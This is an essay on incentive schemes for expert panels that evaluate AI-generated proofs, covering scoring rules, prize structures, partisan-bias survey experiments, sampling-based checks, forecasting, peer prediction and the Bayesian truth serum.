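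Healy and Kagel offer the most substantial challenge. When individual participants used the lottery rule and saw the payment figures on screen, 96.6% correctly reported a 60% chance and 84.8% correctly reported a 50% chance. Without the figures, 92.1% and 93.7% did so. They also had pairs agree on answers in a chat window, which let the researchers read what participants believed and why they sometimes reported something else. Of the 61 pairs using the lottery rule, eight gave an answer at least once that differed from a belief they had stated. Most wrong answers to harder questions came from confusion.

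These easy questions are a weak test of the original finding, because answers can't move far towards 50% when the belief is already 50% or 60%. Healy and Kagel also ran an online version of the Pittsburgh task with about 100 people per group, and concluded that the results depend on the interface. They suggest that the original slider made it hard to give exact answers and that the changing payment figures distracted people from the true chance. But they had changed the participants, the answer format and the calculator, and they ask readers not to call their result a failed replication.

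Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2024) argue in *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* that the most popular payment rules discourage truthful answers. But the two sides give similar practical advice. In the Pittsburgh experiment, 24.5% of reports were false when students saw a short description of the rule without payment figures, close to the rate with no description. Healy, in *PJ's Elicitation Toolbox*, recommends explaining the rule in the opening instructions or an optional pop-up window, and leaving it off the answer screen. A convenor can do this without secrecy by giving the formula to anyone who asks, and only one of the 60 students in the version without figures asked for it.

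Healy prefers to replace the score with a list of choices. Each row offers either $8 if the proof is correct or $8 with a stated chance, which rises from 1% to 100% down the list. The panellist says where they would switch from the first option to the second, and the convenor pays out on one row chosen at random. Someone who thinks the proof is 70% likely to be correct but claims 90% would bet on the proof in rows 71 to 90, where the stated chance is better. The list requires weaker assumptions about how people combine probabilities, though in Healy and Kagel's tests it performed about as well as the lottery rule.

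### Prizes for the top scorer

A convenor with a small budget may prefer to give one prize to the panellist with the best score. That can remove the incentive to report honest probabilities, even if the scoring rule is proper.

Suppose ten panellists all believe a proof has a 0.7 probability of being correct, and the prize depends on that question alone. If all of them report 0.7, they tie, and each has a 10% chance of winning the draw. A panellist who reports 0.71 instead wins outright whenever the proof is correct, which raises their chance to 70%. The others can respond by going higher, until they reach 1. But if the other nine all report 1, a panellist who reports anything lower wins alone when the proof is wrong, which gives them a 30% chance, compared with 10% if they also report 1. The reports therefore depend on what each panellist expects the others to say, and the convenor can't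 tell that all ten believe 0.7.

Asking more questions weakens the temptation, because luck plays a smaller part in who comes first. A convenor can also keep the single prize but draw the winner by lottery. If each panellist's score is 1 minus their average quadratic loss, and there are n panellists, each can have a chance of winning equal to:

(1 + own score − average score of the others) / n

The panellists' chances of winning always add up to 1. Each panellist's chance rises in proportion to their own score, so reporting honestly is again the best strategy. The incentive is weak, though. In a panel of ten, someone with a loss of 0.09 when the others average 0.25 has an 11.6% chance of winning instead of 10%.

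### Stakes and influence

Payment for accuracy also competes with whatever else a panellist stands to gain from the report. Suppose a panellist hopes for consulting work from the company whose AI wrote the proof, and each extra 10 percentage points in the stated probability is worth $4 to them. Exaggerating by d gains them 40d dollars but lowers their expected payment under a $100 quadratic bonus by 100d² dollars. The net gain is largest when d is 0.2, so a panellist who believes 0.7 reports 0.9. Raising the bonus to $1,000 shrinks the exaggeration to 0.02, but it is usually cheaper to find a panellist without the conflict of interest.

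An expert may instead have a stake in the outcome itself, such as a cryptographer who owns shares that would fall if someone broke ML-KEM. The cryptographer's report doesn't affect the share price, so a cryptographer who cares only about expected money has no reason to misreport. A risk-averse one might still overstate the chance of a break, so that the bonus is larger if the shares fall. Paying the bonus in lottery tickets doesn't solve this, because the prize is worth more to someone who has just lost money.

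Rewards can do more damage when panellists can influence the answer. Suppose a referee reports a 95% probability that a proof is correct, and later notices an error that nobody else has seen. With a $100 quadratic bonus, the referee gets $99.75 if the proof is judged correct and $9.75 if it is judged wrong, so pointing out the error costs the referee $90. A convenor could offer a larger reward for reporting errors, or let referees revise their probability before the scoring. The convenor should also avoid paying people to predict the results of experiments they run themselves, since they could cause a failure they had predicted by being careless.

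### Scoring written reviews

A probability shows how much a referee doubts a proof, but not where the problem lies. Paying for written reviews is harder, because a language model that compares each review with a trusted one may reward invented comments. Wu and Hartline's *ElicitationGPT* (2024) instead uses a language model to turn each review into answers to set questions, then scores those answers with a proper scoring rule.

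Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned Textual Scoring Rules*, developed this method on reviews that students wrote of each other's homework in two algorithms courses. They treated an instructor's review of the same homework as the truth. The language model first reads all the instructor's reviews for an assignment and extracts the points they assess, such as whether the first step of a proof is correct. For each point, it then records whether a review is positive, negative or silent. A silent review is scored as if it had reported the share of homework for which the instructor was positive on that point.

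This treatment of silence discourages bluffing. Suppose the first step is correct in 80% of submissions. Under the quadratic score, a student who hasn't checked it and says nothing has an expected loss of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Claiming the step is correct raises the expected loss to 0.20, because the claim is wrong 20% of the time.

Lu and colleagues then choose the scoring rule for each point so that the total matches the instructor's grades for the reviews as closely as possible, while honest reporting remains the best strategy. The resulting scores correlated with those grades at 0.72, compared with 0.29 for the better of two earlier versions and 0.55 for a language model that graded the reviews directly. With only about 23 reviews per assignment and many adjustable parameters, the fit may be worse on new reviews.

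The honesty guarantee holds only if the language model reads the instructor's judgements correctly and misreads each of the reviewer's answers less than half the time. If it mistakes "correct" for "wrong" in 30% of cases, an honest reviewer still gets their real opinion recorded more often than a dishonest one. If the list of points is poor, reviewers still gain nothing by being dishonest, but the scores will reward accuracy about things that don't matter.

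The method would have two further limits if it were used to score referees of AI-generated proofs. First, it treats "probably correct" as "correct". That suited the student reviews, which rarely expressed uncertainty, but here it would discard information that a convenor needs. Second, because the points come only from the trusted reviews, a referee gains nothing for finding a kind of error that none of those reviews mentions.

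A 2026 successor, *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics* (Xu, Lu and colleagues), measures how much information a text shares with a reference text on the same task, and distinguishes this from proper scoring of a known outcome. Its most reliable method splits the reference into separate statements and uses a language model to judge whether the text being scored supports each one. It then repeats this with a reference from an unrelated task and subtracts the second result from the first. Generic praise scores low because it supports both references about equally.

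Xu and colleagues tried to inflate scores without adding information, for example by rephrasing a text, padding it with empty sentences or making its claims more extreme. Four language models judged the texts directly, and each gave the altered texts significantly higher scores in 18 to 26 of 30 tests. The new method did so in none of the tests, although it used one of the same models, Claude Haiku 4.5. But these tricks were fixed in advance, and a reviewer with money at stake could look for new ones.

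The new method's scores correlated less with human ratings than the best direct judge's did, at 0.20 versus 0.54 on one set of student reviews and 0.47 versus 0.63 on another. Direct judging may therefore be the better way to sort reviews when their writers have no reason to game the score, but using it to pay reviewers is risky. The new method also rewards agreement with the reference, so a reviewer who repeats the reference's mistakes will score well.

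## Whether paying for accuracy reduces bias

A proper scoring rule removes the incentive to misreport a belief, but the belief itself may still be biased. The argument that paying for accuracy also reduces bias depends on four premises:

1. The bias comes from too little effort, or from panellists saying things they don't believe.
2. The reward outweighs whatever leads them to do so.
3. The score tracks the truth.
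4. Panellists can do better by trying.

If any premise fails, paying for accuracy probably wastes the convenor's money, and a score that rewards something other than the truth can make answers worse. Most of the evidence comes from older research on survey respondents and students, who were not judging AI output.

### Answers people don't believe

Political surveys are a good place to look for insincere answers because respondents have an obvious motive besides accuracy. Supporters of a US president's party tend to describe the economy as healthier than opponents do, even when asked for an official statistic.

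Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015), in *You Cannot be Serious*, tested whether paying people for correct answers reduces bias. In national surveys in 2004 and 2008, they asked Americans for facts such as the unemployment rate and the size of the federal debt. They offered a random group $1 per correct answer in the first survey and $2 in the second, and limited the time for each question to make looking up answers harder.

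Prior and colleagues measured bias as the percentage of partisans' answers that were wrong in their own party's favor minus the percentage that were wrong in the other direction. Without payment, these figures were 39.6% and 28.1%, a bias of 11.5 percentage points. With payment, they were 34.8% and 28.7%, a bias of 6.1 points. Payment therefore reduced the bias by 5.4 points, or almost half, but the standard error is 2.6 points, so the true reduction could be anywhere from almost nothing to about ten points.

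*Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (Bullock, Gerber and colleagues, 2015) reports broadly similar results from paying people for both correct answers and "don't know" responses. Paying for "don't know" matters because rewarding only correct answers encourages guessing, and partisans who don't know the answer may guess in their party's favour. If a correct answer earns $1 and "don't know" earns 40 cents, someone whose best guess has a 30% chance of being right earns more on average by answering "don't know".

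Researchers later applied the same idea to news in four experiments with 3,364 Americans. Participants judged whether political headlines were accurate, and some could earn up to $1 for correct answers. In the first experiment, the bonus raised the average score only from 10.4 to 11.0 out of 16, but it reduced by 31% participants' tendency to believe headlines that suited their side.

Almost all of that improvement came from true headlines that favoured the other side. Participants accepted 38% of these without the bonus and 52% with it. Across the four experiments, the bonus had no significant effect on belief in false headlines. That is discouraging for a panel whose main job is to catch false conclusions, although a specialist reading a proof has far more information to judge from than someone reading a headline.

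### How large the reward must be

A simple model shows why the same payment moves some people and not others. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and giving the one that flatters their own side is worth e dollars to a respondent. The respondent thinks the other answer is correct with probability p, and a correct answer pays w dollars. The unflattering answer is then worth wp, and the flattering one is worth w(1 − p) + e. The respondent gives the answer they believe only if:

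w > e / (2p − 1)

Someone who is certain of the unflattering answer will give it for any payment above e, while someone who is only 60% sure needs more than 5e. Payment should therefore work best on people who know the truth and have been withholding it. Consistent with this, Prior and colleagues found that politically knowledgeable respondents were the most biased without an incentive, and that incentives reduced their bias but made no difference to the least knowledgeable.

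This seems encouraging for panels when the experts know the answer. But a cryptographer who is 60% sure that an attack can be improved is in the same position as the unsure respondent, and a small bonus may not outweigh a wish to agree with colleagues.

Money isn't always necessary to reduce bias. In the 2008 survey, Prior and colleagues gave a third group no payment, but told them that the questions had right and wrong answers and that accuracy was really important. Bias was 9.9 points with no incentive, 3.8 with the $2 payment and 3.4 with the appeal. Without the payment or the appeal, many respondents had apparently treated the questions as a chance to express an opinion.

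Other experiments suggest that appeals for honesty or accuracy usually reduce bias less than payment does. PoliSciData's *Partisan 'Cheerleading' Accounts For About a Quarter of Survey Bias* describes the political scientist Matthew Graham's reanalysis of 44 studies from 25 articles. Across all the techniques, the gap between the parties shrank by about a quarter. Payment for correct answers reduced it by about a third, or six points on a 100-point scale, while requests and pledges to answer honestly or accurately reduced it by about two points. A convenor can still begin with a request, since it costs nothing.

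The wording of a question can also weaken an incentive. When Prior and colleagues mentioned President Bush in the economic questions, the effect of money and appeals fell by about half, though the drop could be due to chance. A convenor who names the company behind a proof may similarly remind panellists whose side they are on.

### Whether beliefs change or only answers

Payment could reduce partisan bias in two ways. People who know the truth may stop misreporting it, or people who don't know it may think about the question more fairly and reach a different belief. A Republican who doesn't know the unemployment rate under a Democratic president might reason that the president is doing badly, so unemployment must be high. With money at stake, the same person might also remember that local firms are hiring.

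Some people certainly misreport what they believe. Researchers showed Americans photographs of the crowds at Barack Obama's and Donald Trump's inaugurations and asked which was larger. About 15% of Republicans chose the obviously smaller Trump crowd, compared with 4% of Democrats, and trouble seeing the photographs can't explain that gap.

Researchers disagree about how far this extends to other questions. *Partisan Bias in Surveys*, a review of the research, concludes that the gap between the parties often doesn't reflect sincere, considered beliefs, but that its cause is hard to determine. Berinsky (2017), in *Telling the truth about believing the lies*, found only limited insincerity among people who endorsed political rumours, such as the false claim that Obama is a Muslim.

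More recent tests of payment also produced conflicting results. After Trump won the 2024 election, Graham offered some respondents $2 for correctly predicting economic conditions, which nobody could look up. PsyPost reported that Republicans rated the economy 0.44 standard deviations more positively than Democrats without the payment and 0.38 with it. The reduction was not statistically significant, and Graham concluded that the gap was mostly genuine. But Rholes and Wabitsch found that paying for accuracy moved people's inflation forecasts closer to professional benchmarks, and took this as a sign that some unpaid answers had not reflected what people believed.

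A convenor who only needs better answers to the paid questions can ignore the dispute over whether payment changes experts' beliefs or only stops them from misreporting, because either would improve the answers. The dispute matters more when the same experts later advise a government or speak to a newspaper without a bonus. Experts who had only stopped misreporting could easily start again, whereas a changed belief might last.

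Paying for accuracy leaves most of the partisan gap in place. If Graham's average applied to a panel, about two thirds of the panel's original bias would remain.

### Errors that a month's income didn't fix

People who already believe a wrong answer need to reason better, and trying harder may not be enough. *Cognitive Biases* (Enke, Gneezy and colleagues, 2023) reports a test of this with unusually large bonuses. In the study, 1,236 university students in Nairobi each answered two questions with no bonus, then two questions on a different bias for a possible bonus of either $1.30 or $130. The larger bonus was more than the median participant earned in a month.

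In one question, the students had to give the probability that a woman with a positive breast cancer screening test has cancer. They were told that 1% of women in the group have cancer, and that the test detects 80% of cancers but also gives a positive result for 9.6% of healthy women. Out of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer and 8 of these test positive, as do about 95 of the 990 healthy women, so the answer is 8 / (8 + 95), or about 7.8%. Students tended to give much higher figures because they neglected how rare the disease is. A referee faces the same kind of calculation when an automated checker flags a proof from an AI system that rarely makes mistakes.

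The $130 bonus made students spend about 40% longer on the questions, so they took it seriously. But their performance improved significantly in only one of six tasks, and error rates still ranged from 40% to 90%. The task that improved was a pair of trick questions. In one, a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together, and the bat costs 100 more than the ball. The ball seems to cost 10 shillings, but it costs 5. Extra thought helps here because anyone who checks the first answer can see that it's wrong.

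Paying for accuracy did not significantly reduce anchoring. In the experiment by Enke and colleagues, students generated an irrelevant number from their phone number and year of birth, said whether a quantity was above or below it, and then estimated the quantity. Correlations between the estimates and the irrelevant number ranged from 0.38 to 0.60 across questions. An AI system's estimate is a more tempting anchor because it may well be informative.

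The results rule out only improvements larger than 3 to 18 percentage points, depending on the task, so smaller benefits may have gone undetected. Still, the effect was much smaller than specialists expected. Enke and colleagues asked 68 people, mostly experimental economists, to predict the results. On average, they predicted that raising the bonus from small to large would improve performance by 25%.

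Presenting a problem in a familiar form made a much larger difference than money. In one task, students had to choose which cards to turn over to test whether every even-numbered card was green on the other side. They answered correctly 14% of the time, compared with 57% when the same logical problem involved checking whether anyone in a bar was drinking under age.

The students had only a computer screen and about an hour for the whole session. A panellist with two weeks can use extra effort to run code, read another paper or consult a colleague. The results therefore apply more to mistakes that remain after careful thought than to facts an expert missed by rushing.

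### Paying people to check AI suggestions

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested incentives on people judging what they believed to be machine output. The 2,784 participants were US crowdworkers (people paid to do short tasks online), not experts. Each saw ten tables from company reports, with a suggested figure for the company's greenhouse gas emissions "according to the AI", and decided whether the figure was correct. Beck and colleagues wrote the suggestions themselves to control the errors.

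Beck and colleagues randomly varied three things. Half the participants could win a £0.75 bonus if their accuracy was in the top 10%. Half had to supply the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion, while the others only had to mark it as wrong. The first three suggestions were all correct for half the participants and all wrong for the rest. The researchers then measured performance on the remaining seven tables, where four suggestions were wrong and three were right.

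The bonus had no consistent effect. Participants who could win it rejected slightly more suggestions, including correct ones, but were no more accurate.

The bonus may have been too small. Someone with an average chance of winning could expect 7.5 pence from it, on top of a fixed payment of £1.95. Working hard enough to double that chance would have raised the expected bonus to 15 pence. Participants who thought they could not reach the top 10% had no financial reason to try harder.

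The participants may also have lacked the necessary knowledge. They caught 82% of typos, such as swapped digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. But they caught only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules for counting emissions, even though every screen showed a summary of those rules. On one table, only 21% recognized that the suggestion was correct, which required knowing two ways of accounting for purchased electricity.

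Beck and colleagues could not tell these explanations apart. Their result is good evidence that offering a small prize to the top tenth of crowdworkers does not reduce bias. It is weak evidence about paying specialists for every answer, and they warn that motivation and bias may differ substantially among domain experts.

#### The cost of saying no

Extra work had a clearer effect than extra money. Participants who had to supply a correction accepted more suggestions, both wrong and correct. These effects roughly cancelled out, leaving accuracy at 68% with the requirement and 66% without it, and the difference disappeared when Beck and colleagues adjusted for participants' characteristics.

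A panel can create the same pressure by accident. If a referee can accept a proof with one click but must write two pages to reject it, accepting saves hours of work. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the suggestions and another correct the ones it rejects. An organizer with too few experts for two groups could instead require equally long explanations for accepting and rejecting.

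#### Sceptics and enthusiasts

Whether the first three suggestions were all correct or all wrong made no difference to how participants treated the rest. Three suggestions may be too few to build or destroy trust. The radiologists in the mammogram experiment all saw ten correct suggestions first, so that experiment doesn't directly compare reliable and unreliable starts.

Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than anything else that Beck and colleagues measured. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants answered a survey about AI and automation. Those with less favourable views were more accurate, mainly because they accepted fewer wrong suggestions. These attitudes were not randomly assigned, so something else about the sceptics may explain their results.

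The AI's high error rate also favoured the sceptics, since four of the seven scored suggestions were wrong. Suppose a sceptic rejects 75% of wrong suggestions and 30% of correct ones, while an enthusiast rejects 55% and 20%. With four wrong suggestions out of seven, the sceptic is right 73% of the time and the enthusiast 66%. If only one suggestion in ten is wrong, the sceptic is right 71% of the time and the enthusiast 78%. A convenor should therefore know how often the AI system is wrong before filling a panel with sceptics.

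### Paying for the wrong thing

Incentives can also reduce accuracy. In the second of the news experiments, some participants could earn money by predicting which headlines members of their own party would like. Each participant's accuracy score was the number of true headlines they accepted minus the number of false ones. Participants without an incentive averaged 2.02, and those paid for accuracy averaged 3.01. A group that could earn both bonuses averaged 2.42, which was not significantly better than no incentive. Thinking about what their party would like seems to have undone much of the benefit of being paid for accuracy.

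A referee who hopes to be invited to the next panel has a similar second incentive. The convenor can weaken it by promising future work regardless of the verdict.

Paying for accuracy also requires someone to decide what is correct. The news experiments relied on fact-checkers, so participants could have earned money by guessing what fact-checkers believed. Few participants reported giving answers they didn't believe in order to earn the bonus. An appeal to accuracy without money also increased belief in true headlines from the other side, though by less than payment did. These results suggest that payment did not work mainly by getting participants to guess the fact-checkers' views. The risk of such guessing is greater when an AI company chooses the judges, because a panellist who distrusts the judges can still earn money by predicting their answers.

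### Accountability and reputation

A convenor can also hold panellists accountable, either for whether they turn out to be right (outcome accountability) or for how they reach their answers (process accountability). A widely cited 1999 review by Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that accountability encourages careful, self-critical thought mainly when people know, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain it to a well-informed audience whose views they don't know. If they know what the audience thinks, they tend to move towards that view.

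A small number of outcomes is also a noisy measure of a referee's quality. Suppose a careful referee is right about 80% of proofs and a careless one about 70%. After ten proofs each, the careless referee will have done at least as well about 40% of the time, so judging them by outcomes would reward luck almost as often as care. A convenor who asks which steps each referee checked, and how, can learn something about the quality of their work from the first proof.

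But process accountability can reward referees for merely appearing thorough. A referee who knows the convenor values thorough reports may write at length about routine steps, a fault First Proof's referees found in AI proofs. To detect this, the convenor needs another specialist to read the report, and that specialist also has to spend time on the proof.

A public record of past judgements gives panellists a longer-lasting reason to be accurate than a single bonus does. It costs little, and may appeal to experts who care more about their standing than about $100. But concern for reputation can also discourage dissent. Suppose a panellist thinks there is a 60% chance that the other members are wrong. Being right alone would raise the panellist's standing by 3 points, being wrong alone would lower it by 5, and agreeing with everyone would leave it unchanged. The expected value of dissenting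 is then 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 5 = −0.2 points, so the panellist does better to agree with a verdict they think is probably wrong. Accuracy payments could offset this if they were worth more to the panellist than the expected loss of standing.

### Referees who work for nothing

Most academic journals don't pay their referees and seldom find out whether a verdict was right. Referees work out of duty, curiosity or a wish to stay on good terms with an editor, and none of these motives depends much on accuracy. AI adds to the strain on peer review by making papers quicker to write. *More Versus Better*, an editorial by Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues, refers in its subtitle to an "emerging crisis in peer review".

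The immediate problem is that referees lack time. A referee who has ten hours a month and receives four papers can spend two and a half hours on each. If the number of papers doubles, the referee must either halve that time or refuse half the papers. A fee for each report might persuade more people to referee, but it also rewards haste. At $100 a report, someone who spends five hours on each earns $20 an hour, while someone who submits an AI-written report after ten minutes earns $600 an hour.

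King and Worthington's comparison can't show whether paying reviewers well improves their reports, because the Harvard service pays every reviewer. First Proof's funding and two-day meeting gave referees time to concentrate without rewarding any particular verdict.

Accuracy payments are most promising where referees could find more errors but have no reason to keep looking, as may have been the case in the 2008 trial with planted errors. An editor could pay $50 for each confirmed error and deduct $25 for each false alarm. A referee who thinks an objection has probability p of being right would expect to gain by reporting it when 50p > 25(1 − p), or p > 1/3. Raising the deduction would discourage doubtful objections, but would also stop referees from reporting some real errors.

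### Which biases payment can reduce

Payment is most likely to reduce bias that comes from loyalty or a wish to please. A mathematician who privately doubts a proof but praises it to support a friend's company can correct the error by reporting what they believe. The survey experiments suggest that money would remove some of this bias, but they involved party loyalty and small sums, so a panel may not show the same one-third reduction.

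Paying for accuracy may also reduce automation bias when a panellist could check an AI system's answer but accepts it out of haste, though the evidence for this is weaker. Enke and colleagues found that a large bonus helped people overcome some intuitive mistakes, but the small prize that Beck and colleagues offered didn't help people check AI suggestions. Repeating the experiment on Greek teachers with a bonus for giving the fair grade would show how much of their error came from lack of effort.

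Payment is much less likely to help when a panellist can't find the flaw in an argument or sincerely believes a false result. An expert who trusts a mistaken paper will bet that it is right. Payment may or may not reduce algorithm aversion. A bonus gives panellists a reason to look up how often an AI system has been right, but those who can't find a reliable record will probably keep their original opinion of it.

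Paying for accuracy would probably reduce only part of the preference for familiar ideas that Bao and colleagues found. A scientist who marks down a rival hypothesis out of pride might rate it more fairly if paid, but a scientist whose own data contradict the hypothesis should not change the rating.

A convenor can test whether payment reduces bias by offering each panellist an accuracy bonus on a random half of their questions, provided the correct answers will eventually be known. Comparing each panellist's answers with and without the bonus prevents differences in skill between panellists from obscuring the effect. The test should include both true and false conclusions, to show whether the bonus made panellists more accurate or only more willing to accept conclusions.

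## Paying for accuracy when the right answer is unknown

A convenor can test whether a bonus reduces bias only if the correct answers eventually become known. For many AI-generated conclusions, finding the correct answer takes weeks of specialist work, and for some nobody can find it. If specialists can find the answer, the convenor can have them check a small random sample of conclusions and pay panellists for accuracy on those alone. If nobody can, the convenor can pay panellists based on what other panellists say, which costs less but is easier to exploit.

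### Checking a random sample

Suppose a panellist judges 100 proofs and gets 80 right. A convenor who checks every proof and pays $10 for each correct verdict will pay $800. The convenor can instead wait until the verdicts are in, draw ten proofs at random, examine those thoroughly and pay $100 for each correct verdict among them. The panellist still expects $800. The reward for effort is also unchanged, because an hour's work that raises the chance of being right about one proof from 70% to 80% adds $1 to expected pay under either scheme.

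The payment is riskier, though. The random choice of which proofs to check will typically move the total by about $120 either way. If the convenor decided separately for each proof, with a one-in-ten chance of checking it, the number of checks would vary too, and the typical swing would be about $270. Larger and rarer payments also give cautious panellists more reason to report probabilities closer to 50% than they believe. The convenor can counter this by paying in lottery tickets.

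Checking a tenth of the 372 solutions that OpenAI released in October would take about 29 referees, compared with nearly 300 to check them all.

Panellists must not know in advance which conclusions the convenor will check, or they will neglect the rest. They also need to trust that the selection is random, so the convenor might use a public source of random numbers. The checking rate can vary between conclusions. If the convenor checks half of the important conclusions and one in twenty of the others, he or she can keep the incentive per conclusion the same by multiplying the rewards for checked conclusions by 2 and 20 respectively.

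### Forecasting one researcher's verdicts

*[Part 2] Amplifying generalist research via forecasting* (2019) describes an experiment in which the thorough check was one person's research. Elizabeth Van Nostrand, a researcher known for blog posts testing the factual claims in books, picked ten claims from *The Unbound Prometheus*, a history of industrial development in Western Europe. One was that before industrialisation, Britain's legal climate was friendlier to industry than the continent's. She spent three minutes on each claim and recorded an initial estimate. Forecasters then predicted what she would conclude after about 45 minutes of research.

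The main group had 19 people from a mailing list for forecasting experiments. The organisers had recruited many of them through forecasting platforms and events linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible. Participants received a fixed sum, plus an amount that depended on how far their forecasts beat the group's average. The organisers later ran a simplified version with online crowdworkers, who earned about $15 an hour, and the top three each received a $35 bonus.

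Van Nostrand had six hours to research eight of the ten claims, which she chose with a random number generator. The organisers showed her the forecasters' sources and arguments but removed their probabilities and opinions to avoid anchoring her. She saw the removed material after reaching her verdicts, and didn't change any of the verdicts. She later spent three more hours on each of two claims, and answered the others again a week later after rereading her notes. The organisers found her highly consistent, which is reassuring about noise but is little evidence about bias.

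The main group predicted Van Nostrand well. Their average forecast had a logarithmic score of about −0.5, roughly the score for giving 70% to an event that happens. The crowdworkers' average and Van Nostrand's own three-minute estimates both scored about −4, roughly the score for giving 5% to an event that happens. Most of the main group's improvement came from the first two forecasts on each claim. The organisers suggested several possible reasons: one of the best forecasters often went first, averaging two or three forecasts may already have added enough uncertainty, and later forecasters may have anchored on the average, which everyone could see.

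Eight claims is a small sample, and the two groups' 95% confidence intervals overlapped for most of the experiment. The comparison is also unfair to the crowdworkers, who put in less effort and didn't know who would judge the claims.

Asking the 19 forecasters cost about 20% more per question than asking Van Nostrand directly, even without counting the organisers' own time. According to the companion post, *[Part 1] Amplifying generalist research via forecasting* (2019), a dollar spent on the forecasters bought 72% as much information as a dollar spent on her. Together, these figures imply that the forecasters supplied about 86% as much information as her research did. The calculation treats her verdicts as unbiased.

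Checking only a sample of claims would reduce the work needed for such forecasts only if the convenor had many more claims than the researcher could judge. The experiment didn't test this, because Van Nostrand checked eight claims out of ten. Rewards would also have to grow as checks became rarer, so a convenor would save the researcher's time but not the prize money.

#### Problems with the payment

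Forecasters who are paid for beating the average earn no bonus by copying it. Under the quadratic bonus described earlier, by contrast, someone can collect $75 a claim by reporting 50% on every claim without reading any of them. But paying for beating the average also discourages cooperation, since a forecaster who shares a useful source improves the average and lowers their own pay. Several forecasters wrote detailed comments anyway, perhaps because they knew Van Nostrand would read them. The organisers also found the scoring too harsh and doubled the payments after seeing the results.

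A more basic worry is that the claims people can forecast with little effort may not be the ones that matter. The organisers imagined a venture capitalist who asks a crowd to predict which start-ups the fund will back. The crowd always says "no investment" and is right 99 times out of 100, but nearly all the fund's profit comes from the one company the crowd got wrong. Likewise, a panel that accepts every proof from a reliable AI system could have a similarly accurate record without being useful.

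### Predicting the judge instead of the truth

The forecasters were paid for predicting Van Nostrand's judgments, so they had to predict any biases she had too. Readers of the companion post raised two objections related to this. One suggested that Van Nostrand and the main group might share biases, such as a readiness to reject conventional wisdom, which would make the group look more accurate than it was and exaggerate its lead over the crowdworkers. Another pointed out that a forecaster who believes the judge is systematically biased earns nothing for telling her so. This reader preferred a looser system in which people submit research and the judge pays what she thinks it is worth, since judging research is usually easier than doing it.

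An organiser replied that the experiment was meant only to get closer to the truth than most other methods do, not to reach it directly. The organisers also expected a standard process to have advantages over case-by-case payment, because it produces calibration statistics and lets forecasters learn from a visible average. These are good reasons to use forecasts, but they don't remove the judge's bias.

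A more useful suggestion was to ask each forecaster for two numbers: a prediction of the judge's verdict and their own belief. Someone who predicts the judge well and still disagrees with her may know something she doesn't. A reader objected that such a person may also hold the belief out of loyalty to a group. To find out which, the convenor can spend the most research time on claims where the forecasters who best predict the judge's verdicts disagree with the judge.

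### Paying panellists for matching their peers

When no one can judge which answer is right, the simplest scheme is to pay panellists for agreeing with each other. But this penalises an expert who is right when the rest of the panel is wrong, and that is the expert a convenor most needs.

Suppose 20% of an AI system's proofs are flawed. A referee finds an apparent flaw in 60% of the flawed proofs and, by mistake, in 10% of the sound ones. Overall, a referee finds an apparent flaw 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 20% of the time. When that happens, the probability that the proof is flawed rises to 0.12 / 0.20 = 60%. The probability that a second referee also finds an apparent flaw is then 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 40%.

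If the convenor pays $100 for matching the second referee, who has a 40% chance of reporting the flaw, the referee who found it expects $40 for reporting it and $60 for accepting the proof. The second referee is less likely to catch a more subtle flaw, which raises the first referee's expected payment for accepting the proof.

In 2005, Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed a remedy they called peer prediction. The convenor uses each referee's report to forecast what another referee will say, and pays the first referee according to the forecast's accuracy. For example, the convenor might forecast a 40% chance that the second referee will report a flaw if the first reports one, and a 15% chance if the first reports none. A referee who has found a flaw believes the chance is 40%, so under a proper scoring rule they expect to earn most by reporting it, which leads the convenor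 to use the 40% forecast. Under a quadratic rule with a maximum bonus of $100, they would earn $76 on average by reporting the flaw and $69.75 by reporting none, even though the second referee will probably accept the proof.

The convenor has to know all these probabilities, and the referees have to agree with them. Nobody knows what share of a new AI system's proofs are flawed. Each referee must also expect the others to be honest. If everyone says "no flaw" without reading anything, the convenor's 15% forecast is nearly right every time, and each referee earns $97.75, compared with an average of $85 for honest referees, who have to read the proofs.

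Later versions remove this reward for laziness by comparing answers across several tasks. The convenor pays referees for agreeing on the same proof and deducts an amount for agreement on unrelated proofs. Referees who always accept agree as often on unrelated proofs as on the same proof, so they earn nothing. The table gives the average payment in each case.

| What the referee does | $100 for a match | Peer prediction | Match minus unrelated match |
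|---|---|---|---|
| Finds a flaw and reports it | $40 | $76 | $20 |
| Finds a flaw and hides it | $60 | $69.75 | −$20 |
| Finds no flaw and says so | $85 | $87.25 | $5 |
| Finds no flaw but reports one | $15 | $81 | −$5 |
| Says "no flaw" unread, as everyone else does | $100 | $97.75 | $0 |

Subtracting matches on unrelated proofs doesn't prevent collusion. If the referees agree to reject every proof with an odd number of pages, they will always match on the same proof and half the time on unrelated ones, for an average of $50. Honest referees would average $8. Referees can also be paid for a shared bias without conspiring, for example if they all dislike clumsy English and reject proofs that contain it.

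### The Bayesian truth serum

In 2004 Drazen Prelec published a method that doesn't require the convenor to know any probabilities beforehand. In the Bayesian truth serum, each panellist gives a verdict and also predicts what share of the panel will give each verdict. A verdict earns a high score if it is more common than the panel predicted:

verdict score = ln (actual share / average predicted share)

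Suppose the panel's average prediction, calculated as a geometric mean, is that 10% will reject a proof, and 25% do. Everyone who rejected it scores ln(0.25 / 0.10) = 0.92. Those who accepted it score ln(0.75 / 0.90) = −0.18, although they are in the majority. Panellists earn a second score for how close their predicted shares are to the actual ones, which gives them a reason to predict carefully.

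The method relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence about what others think. In the example above, a referee who finds a flaw expects 40% of colleagues to find one, while a referee who finds none expects 15%. The first referee therefore expects rejections to be more common than the panel predicts. In a large panel, that referee's expected verdict score is about 0.28 for rejecting the proof and −0.29 for accepting it. For a referee who finds no flaw, the expected score is 0.03 for accepting and −0.37 for rejecting.

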